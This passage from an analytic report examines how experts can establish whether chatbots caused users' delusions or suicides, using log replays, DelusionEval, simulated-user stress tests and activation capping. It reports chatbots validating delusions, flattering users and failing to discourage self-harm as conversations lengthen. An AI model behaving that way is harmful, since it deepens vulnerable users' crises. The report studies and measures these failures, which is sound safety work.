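A lack of reversal would be harder to interpret. After the company restores the old version of the model, the person may keep a belief, and the model may keep behaving the same way for a while because the sycophantic replies remain in its context. Mehta and colleagues' results suggest that this carry-over can be strong.

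The episode was also too short to show much about suicide rates. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users at the time. At the global suicide rate, about 490 of them would have died by suicide in any four days, and chance alone would change that number by more than 44 about one time in twenty. The update would have had to raise suicides by roughly 9% to stand out, even if someone had counted every death.

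OpenAI may have better evidence. Before the release, it ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users while others kept the old one. If it chose those users at random, as companies usually do, comparing the two groups' later messages would avoid most of the problems of a before-and-after comparison, though the test was probably too small to detect rare crises. The company looked at ratings and usage, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

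Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before this update's release, so it could have affected him only if he was in an earlier test. His parents' claims are about GPT-4o's design more generally.

Longer comparisons around April 2025 also make it hard to separate the effect of the sycophantic update from other causes. Of the 185 reports of harm in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 86 gave a date for when the harm began, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. The update lasted only a few days. OpenAI also gave ChatGPT memory across conversations that April, and the number of users was growing. The survey opened in August 2025, when people may have been more likely to report recent events than old ones.

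For a permanent update, an analyst can use an interrupted time series, which fits a line to the data before the update and allows it to change afterwards:

outcome = a + b × time + c × (after the update) + d × (time since the update)

Here c is the immediate jump and d is the change in slope. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) applies this method to a forum for people with AI partners, using the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as the date of the change. If mood in such a group fell after the update, the cause might be grief for the old model rather than greater harm from the new one.

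### Psychological autopsy

When the user has died, an expert may do a psychological autopsy, which reconstructs the user's state of mind from records and interviews with relatives, friends, teachers and doctors. Investigators in Los Angeles developed the method in the 1950s to help the coroner decide whether unclear deaths were suicides. Researchers have since used it to study why people die by suicide, which is a harder question.

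The method can uncover causes that the log omits, such as a breakup or a drinking problem. Its main weakness is that the witnesses know the outcome. After a suicide, relatives search their memories for signs and may give ordinary events a meaning they did not have at the time. Guilt may lead a parent to emphasize the chatbot, while a doctor who fears blame may emphasize how well the patient seemed. A lawsuit strengthens these pressures.

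Relatives may also have seen a different part of the person's life. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, people reporting on someone else were more likely to describe a loss of insight than people reporting on themselves, by 38 percentage points. This may be because people with delusions don't recognize them, but families may also be more likely to report severe cases.

An expert can reduce some of these biases by interviewing witnesses before they read the log, asking everyone the same questions, and checking their answers against messages they sent before the death. Asking about illness, losses and conflict before mentioning the chatbot also helps. Researchers often interview the families of a comparison group, such as people of the same age who died in accidents. For a chatbot case, the most useful comparison would be people who used the same product heavily and came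 to no harm, but few families would have reason to study their logs.

### What clinicians have reported

Clinicians have the advantage of seeing patients during or soon after an episode. A Danish team that included the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of 53,974 psychiatric patients from September 2022 to June 2025 and found 126 whose notes mentioned chatbots. For 38 of these, the notes were compatible with harm, including delusions in 11 cases and suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. Thirty-two patients appeared to use chatbots constructively, such as for company or to learn about their illness.

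These counts cannot give a rate of harm, because clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that entries about potentially harmful use increased over time, but more patients were using chatbots and more clinicians were probably thinking to ask. The notes also don't show how the same patients would have fared without a chatbot. Østergaard still considers the evidence strong enough to call chatbot use risky for people with severe illnesses such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That is a reasonable basis for advising patients, because a warning requires less proof than a finding about what caused one person's illness.

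Individual case reports contain more detail. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose clinicians judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors that affected the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and decline, rather than the primary cause. This kind of conclusion is probably more realistic than "the chatbot caused the psychosis", though it does not show how much each factor contributed.

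Doctors investigating a suspected drug reaction often check whether the patient improves after stopping the drug. The same check could help with plaintiffs who survived, such as Mariah Hill and Garrett Works. The check is least informative when several things change together. A patient admitted to hospital may lose access to the chatbot, stop using drugs, start medication and begin to sleep in the same week.

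Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had lost touch with reality while using chatbots. Many had started with practical tasks and only later moved to emotional support, role-play or grand joint projects. This is some evidence against the idea that people in such cases were always seeking help for an existing crisis. But an illness that developed after they started could also explain the change in use. All nine also already believed that the chatbot was involved.

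### Illness as a rival cause and as an amplifier

Many people who report harm from chatbots had a psychiatric illness beforehand. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 32% of all reports included an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but the form for relatives and friends had no question about this. Among people reporting on themselves, the share was 55%. The clinicians who coded the reports suspected a first episode of a new illness in 45% of all cases, although their agreement on this was poor.

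An earlier illness could be the real cause of the harm, or it could make a person more susceptible to the chatbot. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains the second possibility as a feedback loop. The user expresses a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, and the user becomes more convinced and writes a message that gives the chatbot more to validate. Some people with psychosis reach firm conclusions from very little evidence, so each validation may affect them more. Isolated people have fewer friends to contradict the chatbot.

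Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 ten-turn conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. Because a language model played the user, the result is much weaker evidence about how people respond to chatbots than about how chatbots respond to paranoia.

A simple calculation shows how illness can play both roles. Give the user's first suspicion a strength of 1, and suppose that each exchange adds a fraction g of whatever the previous exchange added. The total is

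1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

If g is 0.5, the suspicion eventually doubles. If g is 0.8, perhaps because the user is isolated and the chatbot very agreeable, it grows to five times its original strength. Suppose the suspicion starts at a strength of 1 and the user will act on it once it reaches 4. The isolated user acts, but without the chatbot the suspicion would have stayed at 1 and the user would not have acted. If illness had given the suspicion a strength of 4 from the start, the user would have acted even without the chatbot.

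A user's illness and the chatbot may both be but-for causes of the harm, so proving that the user was ill does not rule out the chatbot as a cause. It is also possible that the chatbot strengthened the user's belief but was not necessary for the act. To distinguish these possibilities, an expert needs evidence of how severe the illness was before the user began talking to the chatbot and how it usually developed. If a user had three similar episodes before chatbots existed and recovered from each without hurting anyone, the expert should ask what was different about the fourth episode, which ended in harm.

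In a lawsuit from July 2026, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking and behaviour before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*). OpenAI could answer that mania and suicide attempts are known risks of bipolar disorder. He could reply that these risks made the encouragement more dangerous. The rule about unusually vulnerable victims would help him if he proved that wrongful conduct caused some of the harm.

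A user may not need to be ill to become convinced of something false. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, the user reasons perfectly and starts out undecided between a true belief and a false one. Half of the simulated users became at least 99% certain of the false belief within 100 rounds when the chatbot was completely sycophantic, compared with almost none when it was impartial.

The model also shows why the user's initial confidence in the false belief matters. With its settings, each message that supports the belief multiplies the user's odds that it is true by 1.5. An undecided user needs 12 more supporting messages than opposing ones to reach 99% certainty, while a user who already thinks the belief 90% likely needs only six more. The second user also expresses the belief more often, which gives a sycophantic chatbot more chances to support it. Real people do not update their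 beliefs so predictably, so an expert can use the model to explain how a healthy person might come to hold a false belief, but not to estimate how many messages it took.

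## Replaying the log to test the final reply

An expert may be able to run a replay, which means giving the model the real history up to a chosen message and recording its reply. By repeating this with parts of the history changed, the expert can test experimentally what made the final reply more or less likely. Evidence about what caused a user's crisis is mostly observational, because nobody can rerun the user's life without the chatbot.

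### Restoring the chatbot

The expert first has to restore the original model, if the company still has it, and rebuild the context the model had when it wrote the final reply.

An outside expert who replays the log through the API, the interface programmers use to send text to a company's models, may get different behaviour from what the app would show. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the API with the ChatGPT app in 56 conversations of 20 turns, with another language model playing a user drawn to conspiracies or delusions. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, and in the app it referred the user to help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, so an expert can't apply one fixed correction to API results.

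The API's behaviour also changed over time. In an August 2025 test, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model in October, the ratio had reversed.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tried to make the API behave like the app by adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts and adjusting the sampling settings. Neither change reliably reproduced the app's behaviour. An expert who has only the API should therefore describe the replay results as evidence about a system related to the app.

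The replayed log should keep the real names, under a protective order if necessary. Moore and colleagues worried that the substitute names in their test data, some of which included professional titles, might signal to a model that it was being tested. Anthropic found that the internal activity of its Sonnet 5 model largely distinguished tests from real use, although this had a modest effect on the model's behaviour.

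### Running the comparisons

A single rerun is very weak evidence because the model picks words by a weighted random draw and can reply differently each time. If the model would give a harmful reply to this context 62% of the time, three reruns would all be safe about one time in 18 (0.38³ ≈ 5.5%). A company could then present those reruns in good faith as proof that its chatbot does not behave this way.

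The expert should instead generate a few hundred replies. Raters then decide which are harmful, without knowing which version of the history produced each reply. The expert repeats this with one thing changed at a time. These results are invented, with 200 replies in each row:

| What the model receives | Harmful replies | 95% confidence interval | What a comparison with the first row estimates |
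|---|---|---|---|
| Full original context | 62% | 55–68% | – |
| Full context without stored memory | 55% | 48–62% | The effect of the memory notes |
| Stored memory and the last 20 messages | 30% | 24–37% | The effect of the older conversation |
| The user's last message alone | 8% | 5–13% | The effect of everything before that message |
| Full context, with the chatbot's earlier replies replaced by safe ones | 22% | 17–28% | The effect of what the chatbot wrote earlier |
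| Full context, given to a newer model | 5% | 3–9% | The effect of switching models at the last moment |

A single-turn evaluation would have found only the 8% rate and missed most of the problem. Replacing the chatbot's earlier replies lowers the rate from 62% to 22%, a drop of 40 percentage points (confidence interval 31 to 49). The expert decided which history the model received, so confounding is not a concern. The probability of necessity is at least 1 − 22/62, or about 65%, so if the user had written the same messages but the chatbot's earlier replies had been safe, the final reply would probably not have been harmful.

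Removing the memory notes lowers the rate by 7 points, but the interval runs from −3 to 17, so this test can't show whether memory mattered. The expert would need nearly 800 replies in each row to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

The intervals account only for random variation in sampling the replies. If the expert has used the wrong system prompt, generating more replies will narrow the intervals but won't correct the resulting error.

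Shortening the history removes useful information, such as what "home" meant to Sewell Setzer, along with harmful influence, so in some logs the final reply might get worse.

If the restored model gives a harmful reply only 2% of the time, the log still shows that the reply happened. Either the user was unlucky or the restored context is missing something. Bad luck is a weak excuse for a widely used product, since a 2% chance means, on average, one harmful reply in every 50 such situations.

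### Editing the chatbot's earlier replies

Replacing earlier replies comes closest to testing cumulative influence, at least on the chatbot's side. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* with 2,973 recorded conversations about tasks such as coding and mathematics. They kept the users' messages, replaced every earlier chatbot reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again.

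The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, but many individual results changed. On the tasks scored as right or wrong, 51% of failures became successes and 15% of successes became failures. Some of these results would have changed in any rerun. To account for this, Li and colleagues also reran the unedited history for 40 conversations with one model, and the edited versions still did better.

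They also checked whether the shorter history caused the effect, by repeating "Acknowledged" until it was as long as the original reply. The effect was almost identical. An expert can run the same check on a companion log.

A neutral word is a poor replacement in a companion log, however, because it would erase the crisis referrals along with the harmful replies. It would be better to leave the good replies alone and have clinicians write safe versions of the harmful ones, without knowing how the conversation ended.

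Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, letting the model rewrite everything after it. In 64% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, and usually more than one did. Most replacements made no difference. Replacing a reply near the end was no more likely to change the result than replacing an earlier one, which is some evidence against the idea that the latest messages influence a model most. But these were short tasks with correct answers, so the pattern may differ in months of emotional conversation.

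If a log contains thousands of replies, an expert could start by replacing a month of them at a time, then look more closely at the months that affect the final reply. Each test needs repeated runs, even if the company can switch off the random draw. With the draw set to its least random, only 43 of 60 selected edits had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

Every such test is limited by keeping the user's messages fixed. A user who had received safer replies in February would probably have written different messages in March. The replay therefore measures how the chatbot's earlier words affected its final reply through the model's context, but not how they affected it by changing what the user wrote. The edited conversation may also stop making sense. If an edited reply disagrees with the user and his next message thanks the chatbot for agreeing, the model may react to the contradiction.

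### DelusionEval and longer histories

DelusionEval is the largest published replay of conversations with people who say chatbots harmed them. Moore and colleagues took 589 conversation histories, containing 12,591 messages, from the logs of 18 people. The histories came from passages of up to 20 messages that clearly showed at least one of 16 chatbot behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

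For each user message in a passage, the tested model received the original transcript up to that point and wrote one reply. Another language model, GPT-5.1, scored the reply. Moore and colleagues never added the new reply to the history, so the next test also used the original transcript.

Replaying the log bases every test on what a real person wrote and puts all the models in the same situations. But a safer model has to continue a conversation that it might never have gotten into. The method also cannot show drift that builds up from a model's own replies.

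To test the effect of a longer history, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, was given each passage with up to 400 of the messages that came before it. With no added messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies in the relevant passages. With 350 added messages, it failed in 41.1%.

A longer history could have this effect because it contains more bad replies for the model to imitate, or for some other reason. Moore and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a regression for each category of behaviour:

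chance of the behaviour = a + b × (added messages / 100) + c × (share of earlier chatbot replies with that behaviour / 10 percentage points)

Here b is the effect of another 100 messages when the share of earlier replies showing the behaviour stays the same. Each additional 100 messages raised relationship behaviours, such as expressing romantic interest, by about 6 percentage points and delusional behaviours by about 4, and lowered the discouragement of harm by about 4. So the model was not simply repeating more examples of the same behaviour.

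Sycophancy and the facilitation of harm did not clearly change with conversation length. A plaintiff's expert therefore can't cite DelusionEval as evidence that long conversations make chatbots more sycophantic. The harm result is less informative, because GPT-5.4 facilitated harm in fewer than 1% of its replies in the main test, which left little to measure.

The control leaves other explanations open. The added messages include the user's despair and other kinds of chatbot behaviour, either of which could have affected the model. The passages tested at each length may also differ, because only those deep in a long conversation had 350 earlier messages to add. If people in such conversations were harder to respond to well, the rise of 11 points overstates the effect of length. Moore and colleagues repeated the analysis on a constant set of passages for delusional behaviours and for discouraging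 violence, but the self-harm figures remain open to this objection. They also come from only six people. When an expert replays one final message, the passage is the same at every length, so differences between passages can't affect the result.

*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) found that a longer history can make a model either riskier or safer. A researcher played a user who came to believe he was living in a simulation, and ChatGPT went along with the belief. Five models then answered the same worrying messages after none, 50 or all 116 turns of this conversation. GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 to 1.50 and then 2.12, on a scale from 0 to 3. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant instead took more protective steps after the longer histories, such as challenging the belief or directing the user to help.

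GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, yet more history helped one and hurt the other. Differences between the histories may explain this. By the end of the conversation that Nicholls and colleagues used, the user thought he could edit reality, which is an obvious warning sign. Hundreds of messages from a real log may contain few signs as clear. To show a court how a particular user's history affected a particular reply, the expert has to replay that user's own log, because neither study can establish this.

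### Why the worst passages look better on a second run

When Moore and colleagues gave the passages to GPT-4o, it behaved much better than the chatbots in the original transcripts, although GPT-4o had written most of the replies in them:

| Behaviour | Original transcripts | GPT-4o rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% |
| Relationship | 67.0% | 36.0% |
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% |
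| Facilitates harm | 11.7% | 6.7% |

They expected this because they had chosen passages that contained these behaviours. Suppose a chatbot has a 10% chance of giving a harmful reply at each of 1,000 points in a log. It will give about 100 harmful replies. If an expert reruns only those 100 points, it will give about 10, so it will appear to have improved by 90% even though it hasn't changed.

Another possible explanation from Moore and colleagues is that the rerun lacked parts of the original system. They did not have the system prompts or stored memory, and their version of GPT-4o may have differed from the ones people used. They warn that their test may therefore underestimate how often some real chatbots behave this way. The passages also gave the model at most 20 messages of history. Only 64% of the original replies were known to be from GPT-4o, and another 26% came from unidentified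 models.

If selection explains the gap, that helps the company in a lawsuit, because the rerun represents GPT-4o fairly and the original passages were partly the result of chance. If missing memory and instructions explain it, that helps the plaintiff, because the real product behaved worse than the model did in the rerun. DelusionEval can't show how much each contributed.

An expert who replays only the worst pages of a log faces the same problem. A company could rerun its current model on those pages, compare the results with the log and claim a large improvement. In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of its replies. That rate is 71 points lower than in the original transcripts but only 35 points lower than in a rerun of GPT-4o, so about half of the apparent improvement disappears when the old model is also rerun.

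An expert should therefore always compare one rerun with another. The expert can also test whether the restored system behaves like the original by replaying several hundred points chosen at random from the whole log. If raters judge 30% of the original replies harmful, they should judge about 30% of the replayed ones harmful too. A replayed rate of 15% would suggest that something is missing from the context, and the expert should look for it before relying on any result about the last night.

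*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a similar check that OpenAI has used on a much larger scale. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and generates a new one with a model it is about to release. After the release, it compares the predicted rates of bad behaviour with the real ones. The Decoder reported that OpenAI tested four models on about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the replays correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

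This is encouraging evidence that replays can predict how a product behaves, at least when the company runs them on its own recent data. But predicting the direction is easier than predicting the rate, and an average over many users could be accurate even if the replay of one unusual log was not.

### Replaying the log with another model

A family may want to replay the log to show that a safer model would have answered differently. Anthropic tests its own models by having them continue real conversations in which older Claude models had sometimes responded badly to users with suicidal thoughts or other mental health problems. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%. Opus 4.1 had responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that showed a clear risk. The two tests used different conversations, so the earlier history may not explain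 the whole gap between Opus 4.1's scores.

As Anthropic points out, replaying the log to test the final reply measures whether a model can recover from another model's mistakes, not how it would have behaved from the start. This matters for a design-defect claim because the claim covers the whole conversation. Switching models only at the last message probably makes the safer model look worse than if it had handled every message. A good result is still useful because it shows that a model can reply safely even after such a history, but it does not show that the company could have built that model at the time of the harm.

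An expert could instead give the new model the user's messages from the beginning and let it write all its own replies. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) similarly sends a fixed script of increasingly delusional messages to different models. This keeps another model's mistakes out of the new model's context. But if the new model writes a reply in the first week that would have persuaded the user to see a doctor, the recorded messages will continue as if it hadn't, and the replay will become less realistic as it goes on.

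### The user cannot be replayed

Replaying the log can show what caused the final reply, and could help to estimate how much a harmful history raises the chance of a harmful one. It can't show what caused the person's act, or how much the reply raises the risk of self-harm, which depends on how people respond.

The log may contain evidence of how this user responded to safe replies. For example, the chatbot may have urged the user to call a friend on earlier bad nights. If the user called and later wrote that it helped, a safe reply on the last night might have helped too. If the user ignored a dozen such suggestions, there is less reason to think the final reply was a but-for cause. The comparison is imperfect because the user may have been in much greater danger on the last night.

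Researchers sometimes have a language model play the user, so both sides of the conversation can change after an edited reply. This can show how a safer reply might have altered what followed. In the audit, for example, one safer reply made the chatbot's next reply less concerning. An expert could run hundreds of these conversations and report how often they turned towards help.

Simulated users can behave very differently from people, though. In one of the conversations that Kirgis and colleagues ran, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital while still chatting. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that conversations with fully simulated participants differed from those with real people. The researchers therefore changed only one real message at a time and recorded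 the chatbot's next move. That move changed as they had predicted across four models.

Some researchers are comparing simulated people with real ones, as *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) does for persuasion with data from 84 people. In a lawsuit, an expert could build a simulated user from the first five months of a log and check how well it predicts the messages the real user wrote in the sixth month. If it predicts them badly, there is little reason to trust its predictions about the last night.

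Passing this test would show only that the simulation can predict what the user typed. A language model can't die, and if it writes that it has decided to call a friend, that is only more text. Simulated users can therefore be used to explore where a conversation might have gone, but not to estimate the probability that a particular person would have survived.

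## Testing chatbots for harm that builds up over many turns

Replaying a conversation requires a log, and usually someone has been harmed before anyone examines it. A developer testing a new chatbot has to predict how it will behave over months of conversation with future users. Most automated tests in mental health still score single replies to a fixed set of prompts, according to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. In court, a company may cite good scores on these tests as evidence of care, and a plaintiff may answer that a test of single replies could not have found the alleged defect.

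### What a single-turn evaluation misses

Small failure rates compound. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply in 0.1% of turns, where a turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply, and each turn is independent of the others. The chance of at least one harmful reply in n turns is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If each reply independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 2% over 20 turns and 99.3% over 5,000 turns. A 5,000-turn conversation would contain five harmful replies on average. A user who sends 300 messages a day would reach 5,000 turns in 17 days.

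To keep the chance of any harmful reply in 5,000 turns below 5%, the developer would need a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 300,000 test replies without failure. A test of 1,000 prompts with no failures is compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or 15 harmful replies in 5,000 turns.

Real failures are unlikely to be independent from one turn to the next. If one user in ten receives harmful replies in 1% of turns and the others never do, the average rate is still 0.1%. Over 5,000 turns, though, 90% of users receive no harmful replies and the rest receive about 50 each. An average over single prompts can't distinguish this chatbot from one that gives every user about five.

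The failure rate may also change with the context, so a developer who measures a rate of 0.1% on opening messages has learned little about the rate at turn 3,000. By then the user may be writing more revealing messages and taking the chatbot's answers more seriously.

Some replies are harmful only when repeated. It is kind to tell a lonely person once, "I'm here whenever you need me." A chatbot that writes this every night for six months and never asks about friends may encourage dependence, although a rater who scored the 180 replies separately might approve of every one.

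These problems need different remedies. Collecting more replies helps with compounding, and starting tests from long histories helps with the effects of context. Learning how users change requires evidence from real people, and detecting a harmful pattern requires scoring the conversation as a whole.

### Three tests with simulated users

In the audit, researchers used SIM-VAIL, an automated test in which one language model plays a vulnerable user, a second is the chatbot under test and a third scores the replies. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as validation of a belief or permission to do something risky. They ran each of the 30 profiles three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of at most 10 turns.

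Concerning behaviour, scored from 1 to 10, increased as the conversations went on, and increased fastest when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest. Claude models had also played the user and the judge, so the researchers repeated Sonnet 4.5's test with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9, still lower than any other chatbot's score in the main test.

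Some conversations stayed safe, some got worse gradually, some went wrong almost immediately and stayed bad, and some went wrong and then recovered. A test that scored only the last reply would miss the earlier harmful replies in a conversation that recovered.

The rise in concerning behaviour is weaker evidence of drift than it looks. The simulated users were told to provoke failures, so their later messages were probably harder to answer well than their first ones. A chatbot whose behaviour depended only on the newest message could have produced the same rise.

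Two further experiments, on 482 conversations, are more informative. The researchers found the first reply in each conversation that scored at least 7. When they rewrote the user message just before it to be calmer, the chatbot's new reply was much less concerning. When they instead replaced the chatbot's reply with a safer one and let both sides continue, its later replies were less concerning by an estimated 0.41 points, which is a small improvement but came from changing a single message. The benefit showed no clear sign of fading over the five turns they followed.

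The researchers also asked 27 clinicians to rate some of the exchanges. The clinicians' ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the software's and 0.41 with each other's. The software therefore agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but clinicians often disagreed about what was concerning.

*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used longer conversations and two kinds of pressure. GPT-5.2 played 50 virtual patients, who each talked to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 for up to 20 turns. In the static version, the patient followed a plan that moved slowly from everyday worries to demands a chatbot should refuse. In the adaptive version, software checked each reply for weaknesses and used them to choose where the patient would press next. A conversation ended at the first breach, such as a promise that the user would definitely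 be fine, an offer to act as the user's therapist or an endorsement of self-harm.

The chatbots committed a breach in 87.3% of the static conversations and 88% of the adaptive ones. On average, the first breach came at turn 9.21 under static pressure and turn 4.64 under adaptive pressure. About half of the breaches were absolute reassurances. These can be bad for someone with panic disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder, but they are far from the conduct alleged in the lawsuits, so the 88% is not the share of conversations that became dangerous.

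The timing gives a rough way to separate compounding from a rising risk. Suppose the chance of a breach, p, were the same at every turn. Then

1 − (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.873, so p ≈ 9.8%

and the first breach would come at turn 7.3 on average, among conversations that had one. Under static pressure it came about two turns later than that, so the risk per turn must have risen. The patients' growing demands could explain the rise without any drift in the chatbots. Under adaptive pressure the breaches came earlier than a constant risk would predict, which means that chatbots that survived the first few turns were less likely to fail afterwards. A short test with a persistent user may therefore find many of the failures that a longer, gentler test would find.

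Both tests left out the companion apps. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) included them in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. The team, mostly from Singapore's media regulator, tested Replika, three Character.AI characters (a friend, a therapist and a "bully cheerleader") and four general assistants. They used the public versions of the products, with whatever instructions and filters the companies had added. A language model played six users aged 13 to 68 in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The user was thinking about suicide in half of the conversations and planning it in the other half.

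For each turn, GPT-5.4 judged how much danger the user was in, whether the chatbot recognized the danger, and which of nine harmful and seven protective behaviours the reply contained. The companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful labels per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general assistants, though one reply could receive several labels. Among the companion apps, the share of conversations with at least five harmful labels ranged from 76.7% for Replika to 92.5% for the Character.AI therapist. Among the assistants, it was 82.5% for Grok 4.3, 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5.

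Scoring recognition separately was useful because a chatbot's ability to notice a crisis is a poor measure of how it will respond. Grok fully recognized the danger in 85% of its conversations, yet nearly as many received at least five harmful labels. The companion apps often listened without judgement, but when users were thinking about suicide, they gave a crisis referral in only 5.4% of conversations, compared with 82.9% for the assistants. Full recognition by the Character.AI characters fell from 62–88% when the user was thinking about suicide to 17–28% when the user was planning it.

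The differences between products are large enough that modest scoring errors probably wouldn't reverse the main result. Still, the six experts who reviewed the scoring scheme judged its definitions, not how accurately GPT-5.4 applied them. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, also graded another OpenAI model. Totals per conversation can't show whether the replies got worse between the first turn and the twentieth.

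### Why a model's replies change

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". As an example, it described ChatGPT correctly suggesting a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but giving an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages.

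A plaintiff can use OpenAI's statement, made four months after Adam Raine's death, as evidence that the company knew of the weakness by then. OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time", so its internal records may show that it knew earlier. The statement is about ChatGPT in general, so an expert would still need the chat log to show that a safeguard weakened in a particular case.

OpenAI did not explain the mechanism. One possible explanation is persona drift, in which a model gradually moves away from the careful assistant its developer trained it to be. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and others in which an older model, Llama 2 70B, drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Li's team attributed the drift to the model giving less weight to its standing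 instructions as the conversation got longer.

*The Assistant Axis* looks for such drift inside three openly available models. The researchers recorded each model's internal numbers while it answered as the usual assistant and while it played other characters, such as a hermit or a ghost. Subtracting the average for the other characters from the average for the assistant gives a direction, v, that points towards the assistant. They then tracked each model's position along v in conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user.

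The models stayed near the assistant end when the user wanted help with coding or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation, a user was withdrawing from everyone else, and Qwen 3 32B promised to be with them forever and missed a possible reference to suicide.

Conversation length alone did not explain the drift. The content of the user's newest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position in its next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous one. The drift could also reverse. In one case, Qwen had consistently complied with harmful requests, but after a series of practical questions brought it back towards the assistant end, it refused another in half of the reruns.

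This finding doesn't establish who was responsible for the change, because the user's newest message may itself depend on months of earlier replies. A company could still cite the finding to argue that the user was to blame.

The researchers also tested a remedy called activation capping. If h stands for the internal numbers at one layer, and ⟨h, v⟩ for how far they point in the assistant direction, the software replaces h with

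h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where τ is a chosen minimum. Above the minimum, nothing changes. Below it, the formula adds just enough of v to bring the model back. In tests that asked the models to play harmful characters, this cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering their scores on four tests of ability. A plaintiff might cite it as a workable alternative design. However, the paper appeared in January 2026, and the researchers had tried the method only on models much less capable than the leading commercial ones.

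A model can also learn from the context what the user would like to hear. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students spend two weeks using a chatbot for their ordinary questions. Each student sent 90 messages on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without each student's history, and measured how often the models avoided saying that the user had done anything wrong.

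A short memory profile of the student had the largest effect on three models, raising this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with the full conversation but not with the profile. Even an invented conversation unrelated to the student raised its agreement by 15%. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either the profile or the student's conversation.

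These results fit with DelusionEval, in which longer histories did not clearly make GPT-5.4 more sycophantic. The content of the context may matter more than its length, and some newer models seem to resist the effect. *PersistBench* (2026) isolates stored memory by pairing a neutral question with notes about the user's strong beliefs or claimed expertise. Models often echo those beliefs even though the question never mentions them. A developer who tests with memory switched off would miss this.

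### What OpenAI's tests now cover

OpenAI has published more about its long-conversation tests since the lawsuits began. In October 2025, it described a set of long conversations about self-harm, based on real scenarios chosen because models were likely to fail them. It estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable, but didn't explain whether it was counting replies or conversations. OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-5.1, which describes the model's safety tests, that its tests typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models.

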